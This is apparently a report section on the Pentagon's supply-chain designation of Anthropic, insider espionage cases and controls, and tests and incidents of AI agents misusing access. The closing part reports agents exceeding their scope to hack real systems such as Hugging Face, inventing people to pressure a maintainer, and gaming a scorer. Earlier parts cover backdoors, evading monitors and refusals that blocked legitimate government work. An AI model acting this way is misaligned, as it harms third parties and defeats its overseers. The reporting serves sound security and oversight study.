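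The majority's practical concern was reliability. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the opinion cited tasks Claude had refused to do for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The court also let Hegseth break with Anthropic entirely, because reviewing each system that used Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

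The two courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had prompted the punishment. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations, noting that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. Both explanations fit the order of events, because Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised it publicly at about the same time. Lin's explanation has more direct support in the documents, because Michael wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

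Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it, so "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction could now have to choose between giving in and being treated as a national security threat. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

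The majority's reading is broad. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it, so every developer "manipulates" its model in the majority's sense. The National Law Review adds that a software company could fall under this reading because it can push updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. In practice, the main limit on the statute is therefore the Pentagon's own judgement about which functions it needs.

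### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

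The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings for the executive. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), calls such petitions a long shot in general but thinks this one has better odds because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling.

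The section 4713 designation remains in force despite the victory in California. The National Law Review advises contractors to treat the ban as an active requirement for defence work. In April, the D.C. Circuit described the ban as still allowing contractors to use Claude in work for other customers.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic executives responded in sworn statements that Claude does not change once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. A monitor in Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing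 it.

The government offered no evidence against this. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he dropped the claim and wrote only about the risk from new versions. The Pentagon was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes but did not tell the court that it had found any.

Judge Lin accepted the technical statements because nobody disputed them, not because an independent engineer had inspected the systems. The findings apply only to Claude as the Pentagon had installed it. If a military office uses a model through a company's ordinary online service, the company can replace the model or close the account.

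The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic would hide limits in a future model before delivery and that the Pentagon's tests would miss them. Anthropic objected, in remarks quoted by Law & Crime, that the government had fallen back on this argument after its "operational veto" claim failed. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would fail. Laboratory results on backdoors give more reason for concern than the government's filings, because a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests. But the danger is the same with any supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models. Its case for singling out Anthropic therefore depended on the company's intentions, and it produced no evidence that Anthropic had planned or attempted sabotage.

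The evidence about refusals is also thin. In the California case, the government relied repeatedly on a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The incident shows that safety training can accidentally block legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence that Claude Gov would refuse a military order.

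The overseas operation provides even less evidence about the technology. According to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a conversation with a software vendor. The court record contains no explanation of the executive's concern. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

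### Dependable tools and open limits

The Pentagon's argument does not depend on proving bad intent. Suppose the targeting cell's assistant declines to rank launchers because the request resembles autonomous targeting. The major has a few minutes to decide, and the delay is the same whether the developer meant to obstruct her or trained the model too cautiously. It may also be unclear in practice what counts as autonomous targeting. If she approves twenty recommended strikes in a minute, reasonable people could disagree about whether a human is still making the decisions. Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time, which would be unworkable in many operations.

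Testing the current model does not settle the question either. Katsas pointed out at the hearing that the Pentagon will need a new model within months, and that it could be very different. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

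Anthropic's best answer is that it discloses its restrictions, so a buyer can plan around them or choose another product, whereas a saboteur has to hide a change. Developers also know a good deal about where their models fail. If the Pentagon punishes a company for disclosing that its model is unfit for a task, other companies have a reason not to disclose similar weaknesses, and commanders would then discover them during operations. Thirty-eight people working in AI told the California court that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about risks and safeguards.

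That last effect is still mostly a prediction. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that Anthropic had not shown that the dispute had silenced it, and the California court did not identify any supplier that had removed a safeguard for fear of designation.

The Pentagon's argument is a strong reason not to use Claude for tasks that its developer has ruled out. It is a weaker reason to declare the company a security threat, because the Pentagon can decline to buy a product without declaring its supplier a threat. The main complication is that Claude also reached the military through other companies' products, such as Palantir's, so ending the direct contract would not have removed it. When the government raised this problem in court, Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that procurement law already has rules for excluding subcontractors. A clause requiring contractors to disclose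 and replace particular models might also have been enough. The D.C. Circuit doubted that a less severe measure would have protected Anthropic's reputation, because the Pentagon would have given the same national security reasons for ending a contract.

### Preparing for refusals, new versions and withdrawal

A model generalises from the refusals in its training examples, so it may also refuse harmless requests that look similar. Buyers can protect themselves mainly by testing the model on their own tasks. The Pentagon gives each new Claude model prompts that mimic real work and compares its answers with those of earlier models and people.

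Such tests can miss rare refusals. If a model refuses one legitimate request in 1,000, a test with 500 prompts has about a 61% chance of finding no refusals, while a headquarters that sends 5,000 prompts a day would encounter about five. Larger tests would find more, but they take time and require testers with clearances for classified tasks. Staff also need a way to finish urgent work without the model.

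A new version of a model can change behaviour that a unit relies on. The unit can prevent surprises by staying on one version and replacing it only after testing the new one, but it then keeps the old model's flaws for longer and may miss the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. It also needs the right and the means to go back if a new version fails in use. For a model on the unit's own servers, this means storing the old weights and compatible software and having enough spare computing power to run them. Going back doesn't help if the earlier version has the same unwanted refusal.

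A supplier that withdraws may stop providing support and new versions, or let a licence expire. An online service could stop at once, while a model on the military's own servers could keep running if the contract allows it. A buyer can negotiate a notice period and the right to keep using the last delivered version, though a supplier will probably charge more for these terms. They are easier to agree on before the military depends on the product. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* criticises the Pentagon for replacing a coherent strategy for acquiring rights in AI systems with threats and punitive measures.

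The surest protection against the withdrawal of a model is a system in which staff can replace it. Hegseth's January memorandum requires such designs, but the Anthropic case shows that existing systems were far from meeting that goal. The Pentagon called the risk urgent but allowed itself six months to remove Claude. Contractors had to find out which of their tools contained it, and an AI bill of materials would shorten that search. Even with a standard connection between model and software, staff may have to rewrite instructions and retest agents built around one model's behavior.

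Keeping several suppliers ready reduces the delay but adds testing. A unit that maintains three models and accepts a new version of each every month has 36 versions to test a year, compared with four if it had one model and quarterly updates. The unit could reduce this work by updating its backup models less often, as long as it still tests them on its most important tasks. A backup is of little use against refusals if its developer has trained it to refuse the same tasks as the main model, so testers should try those tasks first.

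## Espionage and sabotage cases involving human insiders

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, but a single employee of any supplier could try to do so without the company's knowledge. Insiders have stolen or leaked secrets from AI companies, defence contractors and military units. No insider is publicly known to have sabotaged a military AI model.

### What insiders can reach in different workplaces

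An insider's job largely determines what harm they can do.

| Workplace | Typical access | Harm within easiest reach |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Model weights, post-training data, test results | Steal the weights, plant a backdoor, or change evaluation results so that a faulty model passes |
| Contractor or integrator | Fine-tuning data, settings and updates for one customer | Alter the data or replace model files before delivery |
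| Labelling firm | Training examples and the rules for writing them | Write poisoned examples or disclose the rules |
| Military unit | Prompts, source reports and the system's output | Disclose how the unit uses the system, or edit the reports it reads |

An enemy with stolen weights can rehearse attacks on a private copy of the model, for example by searching for camouflage that it fails to recognise. Changing evaluation results takes less skill than changing the model. If tests show that a detector misses camouflaged trucks, a dishonest tester could delete those cases from the results, and the buyer would accept a model with a flaw that nobody had planted. Someone in the targeting cell without access to the weights could still tell an enemy that nobody opens the original reports during the night shift.

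Insiders can also carry out just one part of an attack. Banerjee and Aarne, who rate insiders as less likely attackers than states, describe a hypothetical operation in which Chinese intelligence plants a backdoor in an AI programming model. Its recruits at the target organisations, who would not need to know anything about machine learning, then put the trigger phrase into their employers' files.

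### The Google engineer who copied chip and data-centre secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a specialised network card, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The charges did not concern model weights. The files could have helped a rival build a computer for training AI, but would not have let anyone run or alter Google's models.

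During the same period, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company, and later founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his badge so that he appeared to be at his office in California, according to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

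Google's monitoring missed the uploads at first because Ding had copied the contents of the files into a notes program and saved them as new documents. Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* quotes the indictment as saying that this "helped Ding evade immediate detection". According to the original indictment of March 2024, Google noticed him uploading more files from China in December 2023. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month. Google cut off his access only after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched its old records and discovered the earlier uploads, the first of which was more than 18 months old.

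Access control may also have failed. Ding's lawyers argued that a large group of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury did not accept this as a defence to theft, but if the claim is accurate, many other people could have taken those documents.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. Each carried a maximum of ten years, but Chhabria sentenced him to one day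 less than a year, which was still above the recommended range of zero to six months. The case is good evidence that an employee can take valuable AI secrets unnoticed for a long time, but much weaker evidence about Chinese state espionage. The short sentence may do little to deter others.

### North Korean workers using other people's identities

North Korea earns money by placing remote workers in foreign companies under false identities. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges over a scheme that used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Helpers in the United States received the employers' laptops at home and connected them for workers overseas to operate.

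One victim was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors said that between January and April 2024 someone overseas opened its files, including technical data under military export controls. They did not accuse anyone of changing the contractor's AI. But a worker who took the job for the wages could still pass access to an intelligence service, just as a criminal might sell it.

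The identity check at hiring failed. An employer that looks up a stolen identity finds a real person's history, and a laptop in New Jersey makes the worker using it remotely appear to be in the United States. Employers can make this fraud harder by handing over the laptop in person and checking that whoever collects it is the person they interviewed.

Monitoring can catch an impostor who behaves carelessly. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security training company, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had used a stolen identity to pass four video interviews and a background check. He began loading malware as soon as his laptop arrived, and the company's security staff isolated the machine within about 25 minutes. An impostor who did the job well and copied files slowly would have been much harder to detect.

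### The airman who leaked classified reports

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and held a Top Secret clearance. From 2022 he shared classified intelligence, including reports on the war in Ukraine, with an online chat group. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents spread to other sites, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He apparently wanted to impress his friends, so counterintelligence officers had no foreign recruiter to find.

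The clearest failure in the case of Air National Guardsman Jack Teixeira came after he had passed vetting. The Air Force's inspector general found in 2023 that colleagues had repeatedly seen him reading or taking notes on intelligence that his job did not require. Supervisors told him to stop, but some of those who knew the most did not report it fully to security officials. Night crews could also print large numbers of documents without anyone checking.

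The case concerned intelligence reports, but a technician with similar access to a targeting cell's network could reveal which sources the cell's AI assistant uses and which kinds of target it often misses. Enemy forces could use that information without tampering with the software.

### Whether anyone has sabotaged a model

The closest public cases to insider sabotage of military AI come from civilian companies. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said that its commercial models were unaffected and that online reports of enormous losses were exaggerated. This is the company's own account, and it describes disrupted training rather than a backdoor hidden in a finished model.

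In May 2025 xAI disclosed that someone had made an unauthorised change to the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok then brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI acknowledged that the change had bypassed its review process and promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. The change did not alter the model's weights. Users noticed quickly because the replies were bizarre, but they might not have noticed a change that made Grok slightly less likely to mention one subject.

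Court records describe only the insiders who were caught, and careless people are easier to catch. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told the news magazine The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" with Google's technology. An insider who altered a hundred training examples and told nobody would leave far less evidence. The lack of sabotage cases therefore suggests that theft is more common, but it is weak evidence of how many skilled saboteurs have gone unnoticed.

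### Senator Banks's letters and the Senate bill

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, has pressed the Pentagon to treat employees of AI companies as a military security problem. On 7 October 2026 he wrote to Hegseth and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, that insiders in the industry were becoming "a direct risk to military operations". According to the news agency IANS, he warned that an insider could disclose military uses of AI, steal model weights or insert backdoors. He asked the Pentagon to find out which assets the companies consider most sensitive and who has access to them, assess the gaps in the companies' security, and brief congressional staff. Neither the Pentagon nor the companies appear to have replied publicly.

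Banks did not identify a new incident. His main example was Ding's January conviction for economic espionage, which Judge Chhabria had set aside seven weeks before Banks cited it. Ding's theft convictions still support Banks's concern about access, but they don't show that an insider worked for the Chinese state or tried to sabotage a model.

In April, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies to say by 26 May how many employees can access their model weights, how many of those employees are Chinese nationals, and whether the company would tell the government about a theft. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), from Banks's office, lists all the questions. None of the companies appears to have published its answers.

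Banks's view that companies need government help has some support. At a House hearing in July, former national security adviser H.R. McMaster said efforts to counter foreign spying had "lagged way behind". Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI, but has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it created for quantum research.

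Banks and the Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 29 September that would go further than the letters. Large AI contractors would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent tampering, and renew that report every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). They would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about an acute national security risk. The bill also calls for voluntary guidance (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). It still has to pass both chambers.

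The bill's 72-hour reporting deadline helps only after someone notices the problem, and Google took more than 18 months to notice Ding's first upload. The bill covers only companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million and either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. A small labelling firm working for one of these companies would have no direct duty to report, although its employees may be able to write poisoned examples.

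### Vetting and the record of the China Initiative

Vetting is meant to identify risky people before they get access. A background check can reveal undisclosed foreign income, a false employment history or a previous theft. Repeat checks matter because circumstances change. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload. But vetting is poor at predicting what someone with a clean record will do, as Teixeira's case shows.

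Some officials want to pay particular attention to Chinese nationals. Banks and Grassley cited an April 2025 report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people abroad as a matter of policy, and that Chinese authorities can pressure those with relatives in China. This is a reason to ask employees about coercion, but weak evidence that any particular employee is disloyal.

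Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, 1,000 of them Chinese nationals, and that one in 1,000 of the Chinese nationals is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 of the others. The company would expect one malicious insider among the Chinese nationals and 0.9 among everyone else. If it barred all the Chinese nationals from sensitive work, it would exclude 999 innocent people and still face nearly half the original threat. This is true even though the example assumes that nationality predicts malice far better than anyone has demonstrated.

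US investigators have wrongly accused researchers of hiding ties to China. The first Trump administration began the China Initiative in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. According to Military Times, about 30% of its 77 cases accused academics of hiding Chinese partners or funding, but often the rules did not require disclosure or the supposed links did not exist. Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, lost his job after his arrest. At his trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information against him, and a judge acquitted him in 2021.

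Juries convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber and Feng Tao of the University of Kansas, but judges later overturned every count against Tao. Military Times omits Tao and counts Lieber as the only professor a jury found guilty. The China Initiative did catch some spies, including Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain jet-engine secrets from a GE Aviation employee and was convicted by a jury in 2021. The case against Xu rested on evidence of his actions, whereas investigators in many of the academic cases had relied on affiliations and shared publications.

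Software can repeat those mistakes on a larger scale. The Pentagon plans to use automated tools to vet the academics it funds, after its inspector general found that two people were overseeing more than 27,000 research awards. A House committee report prepared partly with AI listed a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays. The laboratory had supported only one, and that essay had no American authors or federal funding. David Cattler, who formerly led the agency that screens people for security clearances, considers such tools useful for finding patterns but wants human analysts to judge context and intent.

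Vetting by origin may also make coercion harder to discover. An engineer whose parents in China receive threats is more likely to tell the company if doing so brings protection than if it ends her career. Companies can ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about foreign income, outside employment and pressure on relatives. Those questions would have been relevant to Ding, who did not tell Google about his Chinese companies. A nationality check would have missed Teixeira, and the North Koreans had borrowed American identities.

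### Limiting access and requiring a second person

Least privilege means giving people only the access their work requires. At the targeting cell's contractor, for example, a labeller might see twenty reports at a time and be unable to copy the whole collection. This limits how much one person can steal or alter, but someone has to remove permissions when people change jobs. Administrators often keep broad access because they have to repair everything. The same limits should apply to AI agents that act with a user's permissions.

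Two-person approval adds a check on actions that least privilege allows. One employee proposes a change to the weights or training data, and the system blocks it until a second employee approves it. This would stop a lone insider only if the second person understood the change and had time to examine it. If a labeller had poisoned 100 of 5,000 training pairs, a reviewer who opened 100 pairs at random would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one bad pair, but might not recognise it without reading the original report.

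Two-person approval adds little if the second person lacks the knowledge to object. The Pentagon has had this problem with a similar arrangement, in which Microsoft employed engineers in China to help maintain the department's systems and Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", entered commands for them. The escorts often lacked the skill to recognise malicious work, according to a 2025 ProPublica investigation described in MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Urges Hegseth to Ban Foreigners From DoD Systems*. The investigation did not establish that any of the engineers had sabotaged a system, and Microsoft has said it will stop using engineers in China for Pentagon projects. Two-person approval also fails if both people collude, or if an administrator can bypass it, as happened with Grok's instructions.

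Banerjee and Aarne also recommend tamper-proof logs. In practice these are usually tamper-evident, meaning that people can detect changes to old entries. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an edited entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. An administrator who controlled the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so a separate team should keep copies of the latest one. Logs do not prevent harm, and somebody has to read them. Google used its records to reconstruct a year of uploads, but only after it had another reason to look.

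### What a monitor's alerts mean

Activity monitors look for unusual behaviour, such as a large download at night. Because malicious insiders are so rare, most of the users a monitor flags are likely to be innocent, a problem that better software can reduce but not remove. Suppose a military network has 100,000 users, 10 of whom are malicious. A monitor that flags 90% of the malicious users and 1% of the others would flag 9 malicious users and about 1,000 innocent ones.

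| | Malicious users | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 99,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | About 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 98,990 |

Only about one flagged user in 112 is malicious. If the first check of each alert took two hours, checking them all would take roughly 2,000 hours, or a year's work for one investigator. If the network ran the monitor every month and its mistakes were independent, about 11% of innocent users would be flagged at least once a year. In practice, the monitor would probably flag the same innocent people repeatedly, such as analysts who work nights or read Chinese documents for their jobs.

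An alert therefore justifies further investigation, but not accusing or suspending someone. The easiest first step is to compare the activity with the person's assigned work. If a second monitor had the same error rates but made independent errors, applying it to the flagged users would leave about eight malicious users and ten innocent ones. The second monitor would help much less if both reacted to late-night work, because they would mostly flag the same innocent people.

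Least privilege also makes monitoring more useful. If only 500 people could change a model's weights and one of them were malicious, the same monitor would produce about five false alarms and have a 90% chance of catching the insider. Investigators could examine every alert carefully. A cautious insider might still stay below the monitor's threshold by copying a few pages a day or by changing training data in ways that look like normal work.

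### Responding once an investigator finds an insider

The organisation should save the relevant logs, then revoke all of the insider's access at once. That includes shared passwords, keys that programs use, and any agents the insider created, since these may keep working after the personal account closes. Delay can give an insider time to copy files. Ding downloaded the files he stole from Google to his own computer in December 2023, after the investigator had questioned him and less than two weeks before he resigned.

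Investigators have to identify everything an insider accessed or changed since the first day of access, not just since the first alert. If a targeting cell's contractor discovers in September that a labeller hired in January has been writing false summaries of reports for a model's training data, it can initially trust only the model versions trained before January. It can go back to the last of these while two other people check the labeller's examples against the original reports, then retrain the model without the bad examples. If the logs show that the labeller had no access until June, the contractor can safely keep the versions trained before then.

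Restoring an earlier version of a model cannot undo a theft. If an insider has copied the weights, the unit must assume that an enemy can test deceptions on the copy for as long as the unit keeps using that model. If the insider has revealed only that the night shift skips the original reports, the unit can change that routine more quickly and cheaply than it can replace the model.

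## Tests and incidents in which AI models misused their access

An AI model on a military network also has authorised access, and it could use that access to do harm even if nobody has tampered with it. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that governments should treat such a model as a possible insider. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The evidence so far comes from laboratory tests and from incidents, mostly during testing, in which models entered or targeted real systems without permission. None of it comes from a military deployment.

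### Why a model might count as an insider

The US government's insider-threat task force defines insider threat as an insider using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The definition requires access and a harmful act but not malice, so it could fit an AI model whether or not models have intentions.

The Pentagon already runs models on classified networks, and the agents that staff build on GenAI.mil may handle its most sensitive unclassified data. The National Security Agency reportedly uses models to search for weaknesses in networks, which could give a model detailed knowledge of their weak points. In research settings, models have lied to the people overseeing them, which could help a model hide harmful acts. Models have also leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues match these three acts to categories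 in the existing rules. For example, a model that copied its weights to an outside computer might be stealing government property. Their source on blackmail is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a laboratory study of models as possible insider threats. They acknowledge that a model may behave differently in use than in a test designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Most of the rules define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that vet and monitor human staff may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this could make a model a greater risk than an employee. This may overstate the risk, because the Pentagon does test models before installing them, but those tests mainly check whether the software is secure and does its job. A model could pass them and still misuse its access later.

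### Attacks on simulated and real targets in British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed test results. In one simulated hacking exercise, it recorded whether OpenAI's models attacked software without permission. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in this case getting malicious code into an open-source project, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rates count only completed attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tried and how skilled it was.

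AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A commander who requires an agent to ask before acting would therefore need to make sure a person answers.

OpenAI claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and its evaluations include a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from its coding tool, Codex. This claim and AISI's finding could both be true, because ordinary programming gives a model little reason to attack anyone, while the filters that normally block hacking were switched off in AISI's exercise.

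In July 2026, agents in another AISI hacking exercise acted against real people. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). These were nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but judged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant.

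One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The rate of nine runs in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this on its own.

Anthropic later restarted several models from one point in the record of the attack. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Because that point came from a run that had led to an attack, the 83% rate does not predict how the model would behave in everyday work.

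AISI also repeated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The targets in these repeats were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct, but it had reasoned the same way in July, when the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting such behaviour as a failure even if the model thinks it is in a test.

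A model that attacks the wrong target is more dangerous if it is good at hacking. In December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run of an authorized test. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. However, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The test is good evidence of hacking skill but does not show that a model could evade a competent security team.

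### The Hugging Face breach

The largest known incident began as an internal test at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and intended each agent to work alone and offline. Agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI found in its technical investigation that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed limited internal data and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

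OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 joined the attack. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group.

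The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many agents already had the required answers but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

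Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their write-up. They did not verify OpenAI's own report. Their findings are strong evidence of what the agents did but weaker evidence of how well OpenAI responded.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out.

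| Date in 2026 | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the security response did not know what this meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service, which had crashed | OpenAI shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
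| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face had disclosed it by 19 July. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

In September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Help Net Security reported that the agent opened both public and non-public files, and mentioned no harm to patients. The case reveals much less about why a model would enter a system without permission than the Hugging Face investigations do.

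Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, all in hacking tests built by one outside partner. In the tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Because Claude mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, these cases are weaker evidence of willingness to harm real people than the AISI replays.

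### Motive, deterrence, copying and inspection

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from a model "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by a human insider. That description only partly fits the Hugging Face agents. They misused authorised access at OpenAI, building their first message board with credentials the company had given them, but they were ordinary intruders at Hugging Face, which had given them no access. A military assistant could similarly act as an insider in its own unit while attacking another unit's systems from outside.

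The agents' motives differed from those of most human insiders, who may want money or revenge. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* compares such a model to a loyal employee who has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. That comparison fits the Hugging Face case better than a comparison with a spy. To identify a risky model, investigators should therefore look for tasks it cannot complete honestly, as they might look for debts or foreign contacts in a person.

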